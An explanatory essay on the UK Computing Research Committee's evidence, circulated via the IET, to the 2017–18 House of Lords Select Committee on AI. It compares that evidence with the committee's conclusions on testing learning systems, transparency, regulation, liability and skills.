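# The Institution of Engineering and Technology's evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–18

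## What was the Lords inquiry, and why did an engineering institution answer it?

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, set up a temporary Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI) with thirteen members. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out on 16 April 2018 and shaped much of the early British debate on AI policy. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a UK-based professional body and charity for engineers and technologists, had good reason to take part, but the committee's published list of evidence has no entry under the IET's own name. The list does include evidence from the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), an expert panel that the IET shares with two other bodies.

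### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a group of members whom the House chooses to examine a subject on its behalf. This one was "ad hoc", meaning that it had a single task and ceased to exist when it published its report. Its powers follow the general rules in the *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, the House of Lords' procedural handbook. A committee may "send for persons, papers and records", though witnesses ordinarily come of their own accord. It issues a formal summons only as a last resort, when someone whose evidence is vital has refused repeated invitations. Members agree a report's text by majority, and those who disagree may propose amendments but not issue a minority report.

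A select committee cannot make law. Legislation has to pass through Parliament as a bill or be made under powers that an Act has already granted. Ministers have undertaken to respond to a committee's report in writing, within two months if possible, but they need not accept its recommendations. The House may then debate the report, sometimes on a neutral motion to "take note" of it. To change policy through its evidence, an outside body therefore has to persuade the committee, and the committee then has to persuade the government.

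The House appointed the committee on 29 June 2017, with the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones in the chair, and asked it to examine what advances in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. On 19 July the committee issued its *Call for evidence* (2017), with a deadline of 6 September. That gave respondents seven weeks, most of them in the summer holidays. The first page of the call set a firm limit of six sides of A4, but in the instructions at the back six pages was only "strongly preferred", and longer submissions were to include a one-page summary.

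The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and the BBC. A data science firm taught them how to program a neural network, the kind of learning software behind most of the field's recent progress. The House had asked for a report by 31 March 2018. The committee ordered the report to be printed on 13 March, and it was published in April.

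At the launch, Lord Clement-Jones said he wanted "practical and sensible" recommendations (UK Parliament, *What are the implications of artificial intelligence?*, 2017). The call for evidence likewise asked for pragmatic solutions and practical examples, and asked each respondent to explain how they had defined AI.

The first two of its eleven questions covered the state of the technology, its likely course over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and whether the excitement about it was warranted. The third was about how to prepare the public, the fourth about who was gaining most and least, and the fifth about whether to improve public understanding. The sixth and seventh covered which sectors stood to benefit and what to do about large companies' data monopolies. The eighth and ninth were about ethics, the tenth about the role of government, and the eleventh about lessons from other countries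 and international organisations.

Skills came under question 3, which had a note inviting comment on jobs, education, retraining and the abilities that would be most in demand. In question 10, the committee asked whether the government should regulate AI and, if so, how. Questions 8 and 9 covered ethics, with question 9 focusing on when a "relative lack of transparency" in an AI system, or "black boxing", is acceptable.

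None of the inquiry's eleven questions was specifically about safety. The word appears once in the questions and their notes, in a list under question 8, between consent and diversity. An engineer would find that placement odd, because engineers usually treat safety as something to demonstrate with evidence, and only partly as a matter of values. A respondent who wanted to argue this had to do so under another question. Question 9 was the most natural choice, since it is hard to show that a system is safe when nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs.

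### The IET in 2017

The IET traces its origins to 1871, when telegraph engineering was emerging as a discipline. It had 169,760 members in more than 150 countries, according to its trustees' annual report for 2017. Its Royal Charter commits it to the general advancement of science, engineering and technology. It is a registered charity in England and Wales and in Scotland, not a trade association, which may affect how a committee weighs its views. The IET's earlier evidence on energy policy to another Lords committee, *Written evidence (UEM0020)*, described the institution as "technically informed but independent".

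The IET also helps decide who counts as a qualified engineer. In the UK the Engineering Council regulates the profession under a Royal Charter. It keeps a national register of people who have satisfied their peers of their competence and commitment, under titles such as Chartered Engineer and Engineering Technician. It licenses professional institutions, including the IET, to assess most of these people against common standards. The Engineering Council's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2018) records 35 licensed institutions and nearly a quarter of a million people on the register in 2017. The IET nominated two of the Council's 22 board members, more than any other single institution. Also in 2017, the Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering issued a revised statement of ethical principles for the profession, so two of the inquiry's themes, skills and ethics, were already part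 of the profession's ordinary work.

The IET also routinely answered official consultations. In the first three months of 2017 it sent the energy regulator Ofgem at least two responses, *Industry Code Governance* (2017) and *Future arrangements for the electricity system operator* (2017). According to the covering letter to the second, a policy panel of members guided the response, taking account of the wider membership's views, and the institution then approved it on behalf of its board of trustees. A response approved this way carries the authority of the whole institution. By 2017 the IET was also advising policymakers on the unintended consequences of autonomous vehicles, a subject related to the committee's inquiry.

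The full list of witnesses at the back of the committee's report names no IET representative among those who gave oral evidence. Engineers from the standards arm of the American-based engineering body IEEE and from companies such as Dyson and Thales did give oral evidence. The alphabetical list of written evidence has no entry for the IET either. Each paper in that list has a reference number beginning with AIC, and there are 223 distinct numbers, the same as the committee's total, so there is no unlisted paper that might be the IET's.

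The IET may have sent the committee a paper that was not accepted as evidence. Under the call for evidence, the committee would decide what to accept, and the reference numbers run up to 248 with 25 gaps. The IET's website doesn't show whether this happened, because its *Submission archive* offers full copies only for the most recent three years and lists of earlier submissions on request.

The entry with a formal tie to the IET is AIC0030, from UKCRC, a panel of computing researchers formed in November 2000. Its parent bodies are the IET, the British Computer Society (BCS) and the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing. Chris Johnson, then head of computing science at the University of Glasgow, coordinated UKCRC's *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* after a wide consultation of the panel's members. The IET has hosted the response on its website, but the opening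 page describes it as independent and says it may not match the official position of either the BCS or the IET.

That disclaimer is credible because the BCS, a parent body, sent the committee its own paper (AIC0049) and so evidently did not rely on the panel to speak for it. Any case the IET's circle made to the committee was therefore in writing, and the paper on record is UKCRC's. It can fairly be read as the view of leading computing researchers whom the IET helps to convene, but not as IET policy.

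### What a safety engineer needs to know

UKCRC's response more than once discusses safety-critical systems, which are systems whose failure could kill or injure people. Before such a system goes into service, someone has to justify the belief that it is safe enough for its stated use. The evidence and the argument connecting it to that conclusion make up the system's assurance. Assurance draws on verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification meets the real need.

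A simplified train brake shows the difference. Suppose a controller has to stop a train before a red signal. It measures the train's speed, *v*, and its distance from the signal, and uses a fixed value, *a*, for the deceleration the brakes can produce. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*. At 40 metres per second (144 kilometres an hour) and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 1,600 divided by 1.6, or 1,000 metres, to stop. The rule is to apply the brakes once the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance plus a safety margin of, say, 200 metres.

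Verifying this controller is manageable because engineers can read the code, compare it with the rule, and test it at the lowest and highest speeds and on either side of the braking point. Stopping distance rises steadily with speed, so if the code follows the formula, correct results at 40 and 41 metres per second are good evidence that the result at 40.5 will also be correct.

Validation may still reveal a problem. If wet leaves on the rails halve the grip, the train slows at only 0.4 metres per second squared and needs 2,000 metres to stop. The controller will brake at 1,200 metres, as its specification requires, and the train will run past the signal. The fault is in the specification, which assumed better grip, and not in the software. The remedy is to change a number in the specification or add a rule for poor grip, and then repeat the checks.

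Suppose the railway also wants a camera on the front of the train to spot people on the track. Nobody knows how to write a rule, in terms of pixels, that picks out a person in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a bush. Developers instead train a neural network on many labelled pictures. In the committee's glossary, training means adjusting the network's internal weights and thresholds until similar inputs give consistent outputs. The result is an image classifier, which takes a picture and outputs a label such as "person" or "clear track".

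Verification is now much harder, because there is no full specification to check against. "Detect every person" is a goal, and the labelled pictures are only examples of it. Engineers cannot test every possible input, because the number of possible greyscale pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits. They also cannot safely infer the results for untested inputs from the tests they have run, the way they did with the brake, because a change in a picture too slight for a person to notice can sometimes change the label.

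That leaves statistical testing. If the classifier finds the person in each of 10,000 independent test pictures, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 3 people in 10,000. To support a claim of one miss in a million, the engineer would need about three million tests without a miss. Both figures assume that the test pictures are a fair sample of what the camera will record in service. If the developers collected them in summer, the tests are weak evidence of how the classifier performs in snow. If the developers later retrain the network on new pictures, its behaviour may change in ways they did not intend, so the old test results are no longer strong evidence. UKCRC raised this difficulty with the committee under question 1.

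Real railway software is far larger than one formula, and nobody tests every state of it either. Engineers make up for that by tracing each safety requirement to the part of the code that meets it, and each part of the code back to a requirement. In a neural network they can read every weight, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for a child". The IET's undated summary *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* reflects this difference by defining AI as software that solves problems "it was not specifically programmed for".

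One way to limit the damage is to let the camera apply the brakes but never release them, so that missing a person would leave the train no worse protected than it was without the camera. The safety argument would then rest mostly on the old fixed rule. That argument gets much weaker if the operator starts to rely on the camera, for instance by removing the driver who used to watch the track. The classifier hasn't changed, but an engineer now has to show that it will detect nearly everyone, and a long run of good test results may not be enough.

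## What did the IET tell the committee?

The published record contains no evidence from the IET in its own name, so there is no IET position on skills, safety, regulation or ethics to report or compare with others. The closest substitute is the response from UKCRC, a panel of computing researchers that the IET shares with other bodies. The panel mainly argued that engineers cannot easily use their existing methods to show that a learning system is safe, and that this undermines the rules built on those methods. It thought the excitement about AI was warranted, despite some hype about the near future, and expected slower change where data is poor or nobody has a workable algorithm.

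The panel's disclaimer about official IET policy is standard wording. UKCRC used the same words in a response, coordinated by Erol Gelenbe of Imperial College, to an earlier parliamentary inquiry on robotics and AI. Neither the disclaimer nor the IET's hosting of the 2017 text shows whether the IET agreed with it.

### The two files

The IET's website holds the response in two files. One answers all eleven of the committee's questions. The other stops after question 7, so it has nothing on ethics, black boxes, regulation or other countries. Neither is dated, but the shorter file looks like an earlier draft because its answers are nearly the same as those in the longer file, which has tidier sentences and a few additions.

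The passage on safety under question 1 is the same in both files. The longer file adds that drivers in some US states can take extra lessons on how to avoid accidents with autonomous vehicles. The files differ most under question 3. In the shorter file, UKCRC wrote that the changing nature of employment was "likely to continue". In the longer one, the panel expected AI's biggest impact to be on the future of work, and told the government to prepare for "what looks like the biggest disruption since the Industrial Revolution". The files don't contradict each other. Both omit the word "not" from a sentence about valuing natural intelligence, which as written recommends forgetting to value it.

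### Why it is hard to show that a learning system is safe

UKCRC said that safety is hard to demonstrate when the training data does not cover every environment the system will operate in, or when the system keeps learning after engineers have tested it. The panel dealt with both in one sentence under question 1 and returned to them under question 9, but the two problems have different causes and need different remedies.

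Gaps in the training data are almost unavoidable. Suppose a developer describes the road ahead of a driverless car by ten features, such as the weather, the light and the road surface, and each feature has five possible values. There are then 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. A million training pictures can cover at most about a tenth of them, and in practice far fewer, because most of the pictures will show common conditions. The network has to generalise to the rest by extending the patterns in its training pictures. Developers use neural networks because they can generalise, but nobody can be sure in advance that the networks will do so correctly. The list of features will also be incomplete, since few developers would think to include, for example, a mattress in the road.

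Software with this problem can still get good test results. Suppose the car's software misses 1 hazard in 10,000 in familiar conditions and 1 in 10 in unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar conditions make up 1 in 10,000 test cases, the overall miss rate in testing is about 1.1 in 10,000. If they make up 1 in 100 cases on real roads, the same software has a miss rate there of about 11 in 10,000, ten times as high.

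Even with perfect test data, continued learning would be a problem because each new version needs fresh tests. A developer who updated the software every week and wanted to claim one miss in a million each time would have to run the necessary three million tests in seven days, or about five a second. If every car learned from its own journeys, each would soon have its own version, and testing them all would be impractical. With ordinary code, engineers can often trace which functions a small change affects and concentrate their tests there. Retraining can shift many weights at once, so it is much harder to tell which behaviour has stayed the same.

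UKCRC called the result "non-determinism" and concluded that a system's past behaviour may be a poor guide to its future performance. The conclusion is right, but the term is slightly imprecise. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same input, and after retraining it is in effect a different program. The distinction matters because a developer can freeze the weights while the system is in service and submit each update for approval as a new product. The panel did not suggest this. Freezing the weights would solve the problem of continued learning, but it would slow the correction of faults and would not fill gaps in the training data.

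### Would more testing solve the problem?

UKCRC argued that the existing rules for safety-critical and security-critical systems already contained sound principles, but that learning systems would undermine those rules "unless we can require exhaustive testing" across the environments where a system might operate.

The panel recognised that this remedy was awkward, because engineers had widely rejected exhaustive testing as a basis for safety. Even a simple function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Real systems may have millions of lines of code. Engineers have therefore used testing mainly as a check on careful design and review. They cannot trace requirements through a neural network, so they have to rely more on testing for evidence of safety, even though neural networks are especially hard to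 test fully.

The remedy fails if taken literally, but the panel may only have meant very broad testing over many kinds of road, weather and traffic. The panel attributed the approach to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and said it was supporting the autonomous vehicles team at the UK's Department for Transport. Broad testing would find many faults, but it would reveal little about rare events or about a system that changed after testing.

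UKCRC described the whole difficulty as a topic of active research. It asked for money for studies of ethics, law and regulation, but did not ask the government to fund that research. This omission is odd for a panel of computing researchers, since the lack of a technical method was central to its argument.

In answer to the committee's question 9, on transparency, the panel said that transparency offers regulators and the public few guarantees. A company could hand over every weight and every training picture, and a regulator would still not know how the car would behave in conditions that the pictures left out. Transparency has other uses, such as letting an inspector check whether the training set contained any pictures taken at night.

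The committee also asked when black boxing should not be permissible, but UKCRC did not name any cases. Its argument seems to imply that a system should stay out of safety-critical use until someone can show that it is safe, but the panel did not propose a rule.

### Regulating uses of AI

On regulation, UKCRC told the committee that AI and machine learning are "algorithmic technologies" and that rules must focus on their applications. It gave little reason for this, but an example from its answer to question 4 helps explain it. Some washing machines control their motor speed with fuzzy reasoning, a technique that works with degrees, such as "fairly heavy", instead of a strict yes or no. Most owners don't know that this counts as AI. A general law on AI would cover these washing machines as well as the controls of a power network, where a fault might do much more harm, such as blacking out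 a city.

The safety problem comes from the technique, so if rules follow applications alone, each regulator will have to deal with it separately. A medical regulator and a rail regulator who each have to approve a neural network, for example, will face the same gap between training data and real conditions. UKCRC wanted the government to commission studies of regulatory mechanisms that would be consistent between fields. That makes sense, but consistency will only help if at least one field has rules that work.

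The panel went further on transport, saying the sector would "most certainly need new bodies" to regulate driverless cars, trucks, buses, trams and trains, as well as aviation. It did not explain why the existing transport regulators could not do the job, or how they would share it with the new ones.

When the committee asked about lessons from abroad, UKCRC again cited NHTSA. It praised the agency's approach to testing, which is in tension with what it had said about exhaustive testing two questions earlier. It also welcomed a move to count certain algorithms as the driver of a car.

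If software is treated as a driver, one objection to the panel's safety argument is that people also learn from limited experience, and go on learning, yet an examiner will pass a new driver after one short drive. The best reply is that examiners already know a great deal about people. Someone who stops for a cyclist at noon will almost certainly recognise one at dusk, but nobody can assume the same of a new neural network. A fault in shared software may also affect every car that runs it, whereas a learner's bad habit affects only one.

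UKCRC was less enthusiastic about NHTSA's waivers, which allow tests that might otherwise break federal law. It thought them arguably less useful than the UK's guidelines on best practice. Its "major caveat" about the American approach was that outsiders lacked access to the data from companies' tests.

The panel presented that access as a way to improve public confidence, but its own argument makes the access much more important than that. If testing has to supply most of the evidence that a vehicle is safe, a regulator who cannot see the results has to take the company's word. A duty to give regulators the test data would follow from the panel's reasoning better than exhaustive testing does, and would be far more practical. UKCRC never asked for such a duty, though under question 7 it did want interfaces to aggregate data held by large corporations, to help small UK firms build apps.

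### Ethics and liability

The committee invited comments on privacy, consent, safety, diversity and democracy under its main ethics question, but UKCRC wrote almost entirely about safety and law. It asked for funded studies combining ethics and law, especially for critical systems in health, transport and the protection of infrastructure such as smart grids (computer-controlled electricity networks). It also said the law needed updating and legal and ethical experts needed education, preferably alongside the study of technology.

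UKCRC gave the example of a collision between a human road user and an autonomous vehicle. It asked whether some of the blame would fall on the vehicle's operators and on the engineers who coded or tested the software, but did not answer. The panel's safety argument makes this question harder to settle, because a common way to judge whether an engineer was careless is to compare the work with accepted practice. If the profession has no accepted way to test a learning system, there is little to compare the work with, and an injured person may struggle to show that anyone was at fault.

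The panel did not say what the updated law should contain. It also asked nothing of its own parent bodies, two of which are professional institutions. It suggested that individual engineers might be culpable, so it could also have asked what training or qualifications they should have.

### Skills and jobs

UKCRC's evidence on skills mostly called for better teaching of computing science. It said the UK lagged behind many other states in teaching the subject, as distinct from IT training in the use of particular applications, but gave no figures and named no countries. It attributed part of the problem to government departments running their own schemes in isolation. It cited the National Cyber Security Centre's work with schools as good work within a poorly coordinated overall effort.

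UKCRC also saw a lack of scientific research into how to teach computing. It wanted to identify methods that work, particularly for under-represented groups, because gender and racial biases that start in school carry through to university. It wanted the effort to continue beyond formal education so that older people would benefit too.

The panel expected skills for routine knowledge-based work to lose value and skills for handling exceptional cases, above all social skills and negotiation, to become more valuable. For instance, an insurance clerk who processes standard claims would have less to do, while a colleague who settles disputed claims would have more. Lessons in computing science do not obviously prepare people to settle disputes. They might help people recognise when a computer's decision is wrong, but UKCRC did not make that argument. The loss of routine work would also make training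 harder, since people often learn to handle difficult cases by spending a few years on easy ones.

These proposals are small for a disruption comparable with the Industrial Revolution. UKCRC expected automation to undermine assumptions about pay and leisure as well as jobs, but it proposed no mid-career retraining scheme and no help for people who lose their income. It also expected the gains to be uneven. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies that funded British university projects and then exploited the results, while charities and other small organisations might lack the capacity to use the new tools. The panel suggested more support for UK industry and, as a "first step" towards reducing the disparities, more technology education.

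## How far did the committee's conclusions match the IET's evidence?

The IET gave no evidence in its own name, so the only work of its own to compare with the committee's conclusions is an earlier publication that the committee cited in a footnote. The UKCRC panel's response allows a fuller comparison. The committee agreed with the panel that computing education should improve and that there should be no general AI law, but others had made similar points before either of them. The panel's main subject was how to show that a learning system is safe. The committee relied heavily on transparency for this, though the panel had said transparency would guarantee little.

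### Citations of the IET and UKCRC

In the first 210 paragraphs of its report, the committee named the IET once, in a footnote to paragraph 79, and wrote "Institute" instead of "Institution". It was citing *Connecting data*, a report that the IET and the Royal Academy of Engineering published in November 2015, not the IET's evidence. The committee listed the report as one of three recent discussions of how to value data and whether to treat it as an asset.

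The committee did make a recommendation on that subject in paragraph 88, asking the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, to help prepare guidance so that public bodies could estimate what their data is worth. It had also heard a blunter case for this from the witness Mike Lynch, who warned that the health service might give its data away to AI companies, which could then hold the service "to ransom" when selling it the resulting systems. The IET's joint report was at most one influence among several.

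The committee cites UKCRC twice in the same 210 paragraphs, both times loosely. Paragraph 68 says that start-ups struggle to get data because some need a working service before customers will supply any, and others cannot prove their credibility to public bodies. The footnote cites UKCRC, University College London and the researcher Michael Veale. UKCRC did want small firms to have interfaces to large corporations' data, but neither reason appears in the response on the IET's website.

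The citation in paragraph 94 is more misleading. The committee reported that witnesses thought autonomous vehicles, among other uses, needed a high degree of "intelligibility", its word for how far people can understand an AI system. It credited this view to UKCRC and to Five AI, a driverless car company. UKCRC had discussed autonomous vehicles in its answer on transparency, but only to argue that existing methods could not establish their reliability and that transparency offered "few guarantees". Unless the committee received a different text from the one the IET hosts, the footnote credits UKCRC with a view it doubted.

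### Point by point

The table compares UKCRC's response with the conclusions of the committee. "Absent" means that the panel made no proposal on the subject.

| Subject | The panel's evidence | The committee's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing education | Better, coordinated teaching in schools | Adequate resources for the computing curriculum and support for teachers | Matched |
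| Retraining | Lifelong learning about technology, but no retraining scheme | Lifelong retraining, partly through a national scheme | Partly matched |
| PhD places | No proposal | More places, with public and private sectors sharing the cost equally | Absent |
| Visas | No proposal | More visas for AI researchers and developers | Absent |
| General AI law | Regulate applications of AI | No AI-specific regulation at this stage | Matched, for different reasons |
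| Choice of regulator | New bodies for transport | Existing regulators, with adequate resources and powers | Contrary on transport |
| Principles and AI code | No proposal | Five principles and a voluntary code of conduct | Absent |
| Liability | The law needs updating | The Law Commission should clarify the law | Partly matched |
| Transparency | Few guarantees of safety | Essential in some safety-critical uses | Contrary |
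| Gaps in training data | They make safety hard to demonstrate | Audit datasets to prevent prejudice | Partly matched |

### Skills

The committee made its proposals on PhDs and visas after almost every AI developer that gave evidence said that people with advanced knowledge of machine learning were hard to find and expensive to hire. The government had already promised to fund 200 more PhD places a year, on the advice of the Hall-Pesenti Review, a government-commissioned study of the UK's AI industry. Jérôme Pesenti, who co-chaired the review, told the committee that the real demand was in the thousands. The review had recommended a lower figure because universities would first need more staff to teach the students, but he suggested thinking in terms of "tens of thousands" of places within a decade.

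Surprisingly, UKCRC, a panel of leading computing researchers, did not ask for any PhD places. Having companies pay half the cost of a PhD could favour the large technology companies that the panel had seen exploiting university research, because they can most easily afford it. But the committee heard at a meeting with small firms that several were already paying for PhD students themselves.

The government had doubled the number of "exceptional talent" visas in November 2017, from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The committee welcomed this but thought the standard too high for many of the people who put AI research into practice. It suggested adding machine learning to the list of shortage occupations, which would let employers recruit from outside Europe without advertising the job within Europe first. Five organisations could endorse applicants for the visa, including the Royal Society and the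 Royal Academy of Engineering but not the IET.

Both UKCRC and the committee were concerned that some groups are under-represented in computing. The civil liberties group Liberty told the committee that women made up only 7 per cent of A-level computer science students and 17 per cent of the UK's technology workers. UKCRC wanted to start in schools, with research into teaching methods that reach under-represented groups. As a short-term measure, the committee wanted to attract more women and people from ethnic minorities into AI PhDs from disciplines that use similar skills. This could show results within a few years, but it would not increase the proportion of women taking A-level computer science.

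UKCRC and the committee differed more on what the public needs to know. When the committee asked about public understanding, UKCRC called for better computing education in schools and for adults. The committee accepted that general understanding was valuable, but thought that many people would be unable or unwilling to learn about AI in the abstract, and should not have to. It asked industry to tell people when a company uses AI to make a significant or sensitive decision about them. Under that rule, a bank would have to tell applicants if it used AI to refuse them a loan, but a washing machine maker would not have to mention AI in the motor controller.

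### Regulation, ethics and liability

The Lords committee agreed with UKCRC on a general AI law, but this is little evidence of UKCRC's influence. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had concluded, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, that it was too soon for specific rules. In April 2017, three months before the call for evidence, the Royal Society had argued in a report for regulating AI sector by sector. The Lords committee listed both reports among those it had tried to build on.

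UKCRC and the committee had different reasons for opposing AI-specific regulation. UKCRC objected in principle because it saw AI as a set of techniques and thought rules should follow what people use it for. The committee thought such regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and said that its five principles could underpin it later if it proved necessary. A government could therefore pass a general AI law a few years after the report without contradicting the committee, but UKCRC's objection would still apply.

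The committee considered existing regulators best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. UKCRC made an exception for transport, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks. An existing rail regulator would need to learn about neural networks, while a new body might start with experts on neural networks but would have to learn about trains or borrow people from the existing regulator. It is not obvious that creating a new body would be quicker.

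UKCRC also wanted regulatory methods that would be consistent between fields. The committee went a little way towards this by asking the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the government was setting up, to produce common guidance on intelligibility. The Centre was to consult the Alan Turing Institute, the IEEE, the British Standards Institution and "other expert bodies". The IET could have contributed as one of those other bodies, but the only engineering institution that the committee named was the US-based IEEE.

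On ethics, UKCRC asked for research and education, and proposed no equivalent of the committee's five principles or AI code. It wanted money for studies of ethics and law, whereas the committee wanted research funders to require applicants for AI grants to show that they understood the implications of their work and how others might misuse it. That requirement could make AI researchers more careful, but it would not fund legal research on subjects such as driverless cars. On education, UKCRC wanted experts in law and ethics to learn about technology, while the committee wanted schoolchildren to learn about the ethical design and use of technology.

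UKCRC said the law on liability needed updating. The committee found no consensus on whether existing law was adequate, so it asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales, to provide clarity. The committee was concerned with systems that "malfunction, underperform or otherwise make erroneous decisions" and cause harm. That wording is broad enough to cover UKCRC's example of a collision with an autonomous vehicle, even if the software ran as its developers intended but failed to recognise a cyclist in the snow.

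### Safety

The committee discussed safety-critical systems in its chapter on designing AI, though this isn't clear from the 2018 report's headings. Unlike the 2016 Commons report, which had a section on verification and validation, the 2018 report has no such heading on its contents page. Its chapter on risks covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

The committee reported two proposals for testing. Seven academics from the University of Edinburgh considered the decisions of deep learning systems "completely unintelligible", and suggested licensing critical AI systems only if they pass a set of standardised tests, whatever technique they use. This is similar to UKCRC's idea of exhaustive testing, but more practical, because a regulator can finish a fixed set of tests. However, it would not address the panel's worry about untested conditions, and developers might train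 their systems to do well on the tests.

Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia told the committee that people already use systems too complex for anyone to understand as a whole. He suggested breaking them into pieces and testing that each does what it should. This is good advice for the software around a neural network, such as the code that turns a warning into a command to brake, but it is less useful for the network itself, which is harder to break into separate pieces.

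In its conclusions, the committee put more weight on understanding AI systems than on testing them. It accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems and unhelpful in many cases. But it considered transparency "imperative" in certain safety-critical situations, and wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent forms of AI, even if these were less powerful or less accurate.

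The committee's conclusion answers UKCRC's doubts about the value of looking inside a neural network better than it first appears to, because it would let regulators require a different kind of system. The committee mentioned decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, such as whether a patient is over 60 and then whether their blood pressure is above a certain level. An engineer can read a small tree, find the branch that handles a particular case and check it against a requirement, much as with ordinary code.

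Whether this is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often the system meets something unfamiliar. Suppose a decision tree misses 5 hazards in 1,000 in all conditions, while a neural network misses 1 in 1,000 in familiar conditions and 100 in 1,000 in unfamiliar ones. If 1 per cent of real cases are unfamiliar, the network misses about 2 in 1,000 overall and is safer. If 10 per cent are unfamiliar, it misses about 11 in 1,000 and the tree is safer. The two are equally safe at about 4 per cent. A regulator would need to know that percentage before choosing, and UKCRC said it was hard to establish. The tree would probably do worse in unfamiliar conditions too, so the example probably overstates its safety.

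The choice is more realistic for some uses than others. A decision tree can work well on a dozen medical measurements, but it is a poor way to interpret a camera image, because it would need so many questions about individual pixels that nobody could follow them, and the results would still be inaccurate.

The committee also concluded more broadly that it is unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Where deep neural networks cannot yet do this, developers might have to delay using them. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than anything UKCRC proposed and could keep many driverless cars off the road for years. It would still not provide the evidence that the panel thought was missing. A car might correctly explain that it braked because it detected a cyclist, but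 an engineer could not learn from that explanation whether the car would detect the next cyclist in fog.

Explanations are more useful after something has gone wrong. The committee pointed out that an accident investigator needs far more detail from a self-driving car than an owner who wants to know why it chose a route. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the committee that investigators can sometimes test a system again in the same circumstances to work out how it reached a decision. With a system that keeps learning, this works only if the developer has saved the version that was running at the time.

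Reed feared that requiring explanations in advance would stop systems from evolving and learning from their mistakes, and he thought society could sometimes accept the risk if it compensated the people who lost out. UKCRC, however, saw the same evolution as a reason to distrust earlier test results. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for a wrongly refused loan but a weak one for a pedestrian killed by an AI system. The committee had added the capacity to learn or adapt to the government's definition of AI, yet its conclusions on intelligibility do not deal with systems that change after approval.

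The committee came closest to the panel's argument in its discussion of prejudice. It worried that many training datasets represent the population poorly and that systems trained on them would make unfair decisions. It recommended a government-funded competition to develop tools for auditing datasets, with applications by spring 2019, and thought regulation might eventually require industry to use them. UKCRC had described the same problem, but for road conditions instead of groups of people. A tool that detects too few dark-skinned faces in a set of pictures could also be made to detect too few pictures taken at night.

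A representative dataset is not enough for safety. If a dangerous combination of ice, darkness and a broken-down lorry occurs on 1 journey in 100,000, a representative set of a million journeys will include it only about ten times. Developers who want a self-driving car to handle it have to collect or simulate many more examples, which makes the dataset less representative. An audit designed to prevent prejudice might penalise them for this.

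### Conclusions that others shared

Many of the matches are too general to show where the committee got its conclusions. The Royal Society had called for better training in machine learning at every level of education before UKCRC asked for better computing lessons. Imperial College London also gave evidence on jobs. According to Rutland, in *Imperial gives evidence to Lords' AI committee*, it wanted academia and industry to make people more aware that AI could augment jobs rather than replace them. Neither Imperial nor UKCRC would have had much reason to dispute the committee's forecast that AI would enhance many jobs, eliminate many and create many new ones.

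Others besides the panel also had doubts about transparency. The roboticist Alan Winfield gave oral evidence on the subject, and the committee cited his point that access to a system's source code will not necessarily reveal why it made a particular decision. David Spiegelhalter, then president of the Royal Statistical Society, said that telling "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful. He was concerned with giving users information they can understand and criticise, whereas the panel was concerned with proving that a system is safe. The committee's remark that full transparency would often be unhelpful is much closer to his point than to the panel's.

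The committee did not take up UKCRC's call for new transport regulators, and its conclusions on intelligibility do not require exhaustive testing. New regulators and exhaustive testing were among UKCRC's more distinctive proposals, so they would have been easier to recognise in the committee's conclusions than its other proposals.

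## What became of these proposals, and what does the IET ask for now?

In 2018 the government agreed that the UK should not have a general AI law, and the UK still had none in December 2026. Ministers put money into skills, but left most of the committee's proposals on ethics and liability to new advisory bodies. Since 2022 the IET has set out a position in its own name. It wants more legislation than the committee did, and standards for judging whether a finished AI product is safe.

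### The government's reply

Ministers agreed most readily on regulation. In the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), they accepted that blanket AI-specific rules would be inappropriate and promised £10 million to help regulators develop new approaches. The committee had also wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators had enough resources, but ministers did not say whether they would ask it to.

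On skills, the government promised £84 million over four years for computing education, including training for up to 8,000 teachers. It would also fund 450 new PhD places, and industry would pay for a master's programme starting with 200 students a year. But ministers did not adopt the committee's plan for companies to pay half the cost of PhDs. When the committee asked for more visas for AI developers, ministers cited the increase that the committee had already called insufficient. They also refused to add more ethics to the computing curriculum, because the Education Secretary had ruled out further changes for the rest of that parliament.

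Ministers were much less receptive on transparency. They thought that too much emphasis on it could deter AI development, and that it was sometimes "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. The health department objected to the committee's rule on full explanations because many diagnostic tools would depend on deep learning. It preferred techniques such as counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for a system to reach a different decision.

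A counterfactual, like other explanations of single decisions, reveals little about how a tool will perform in new conditions. Ministers offered no other way to find this out. They also did not answer the committee's narrower proposal that regulators in safety-critical fields should be able to require more transparent kinds of AI.

The AI code had to wait for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would first consult on its own role. The new advisory bodies would consider the committee's concerns about liability and involve the Law Commission "as appropriate". The national research funder agreed that grant applicants should think about misuse, but planned to rely on its existing review process. The Ministry of Defence gave the firmest refusal. It had no plans to change its definition of an autonomous system, although the committee had found that it differed from other countries'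 definitions.

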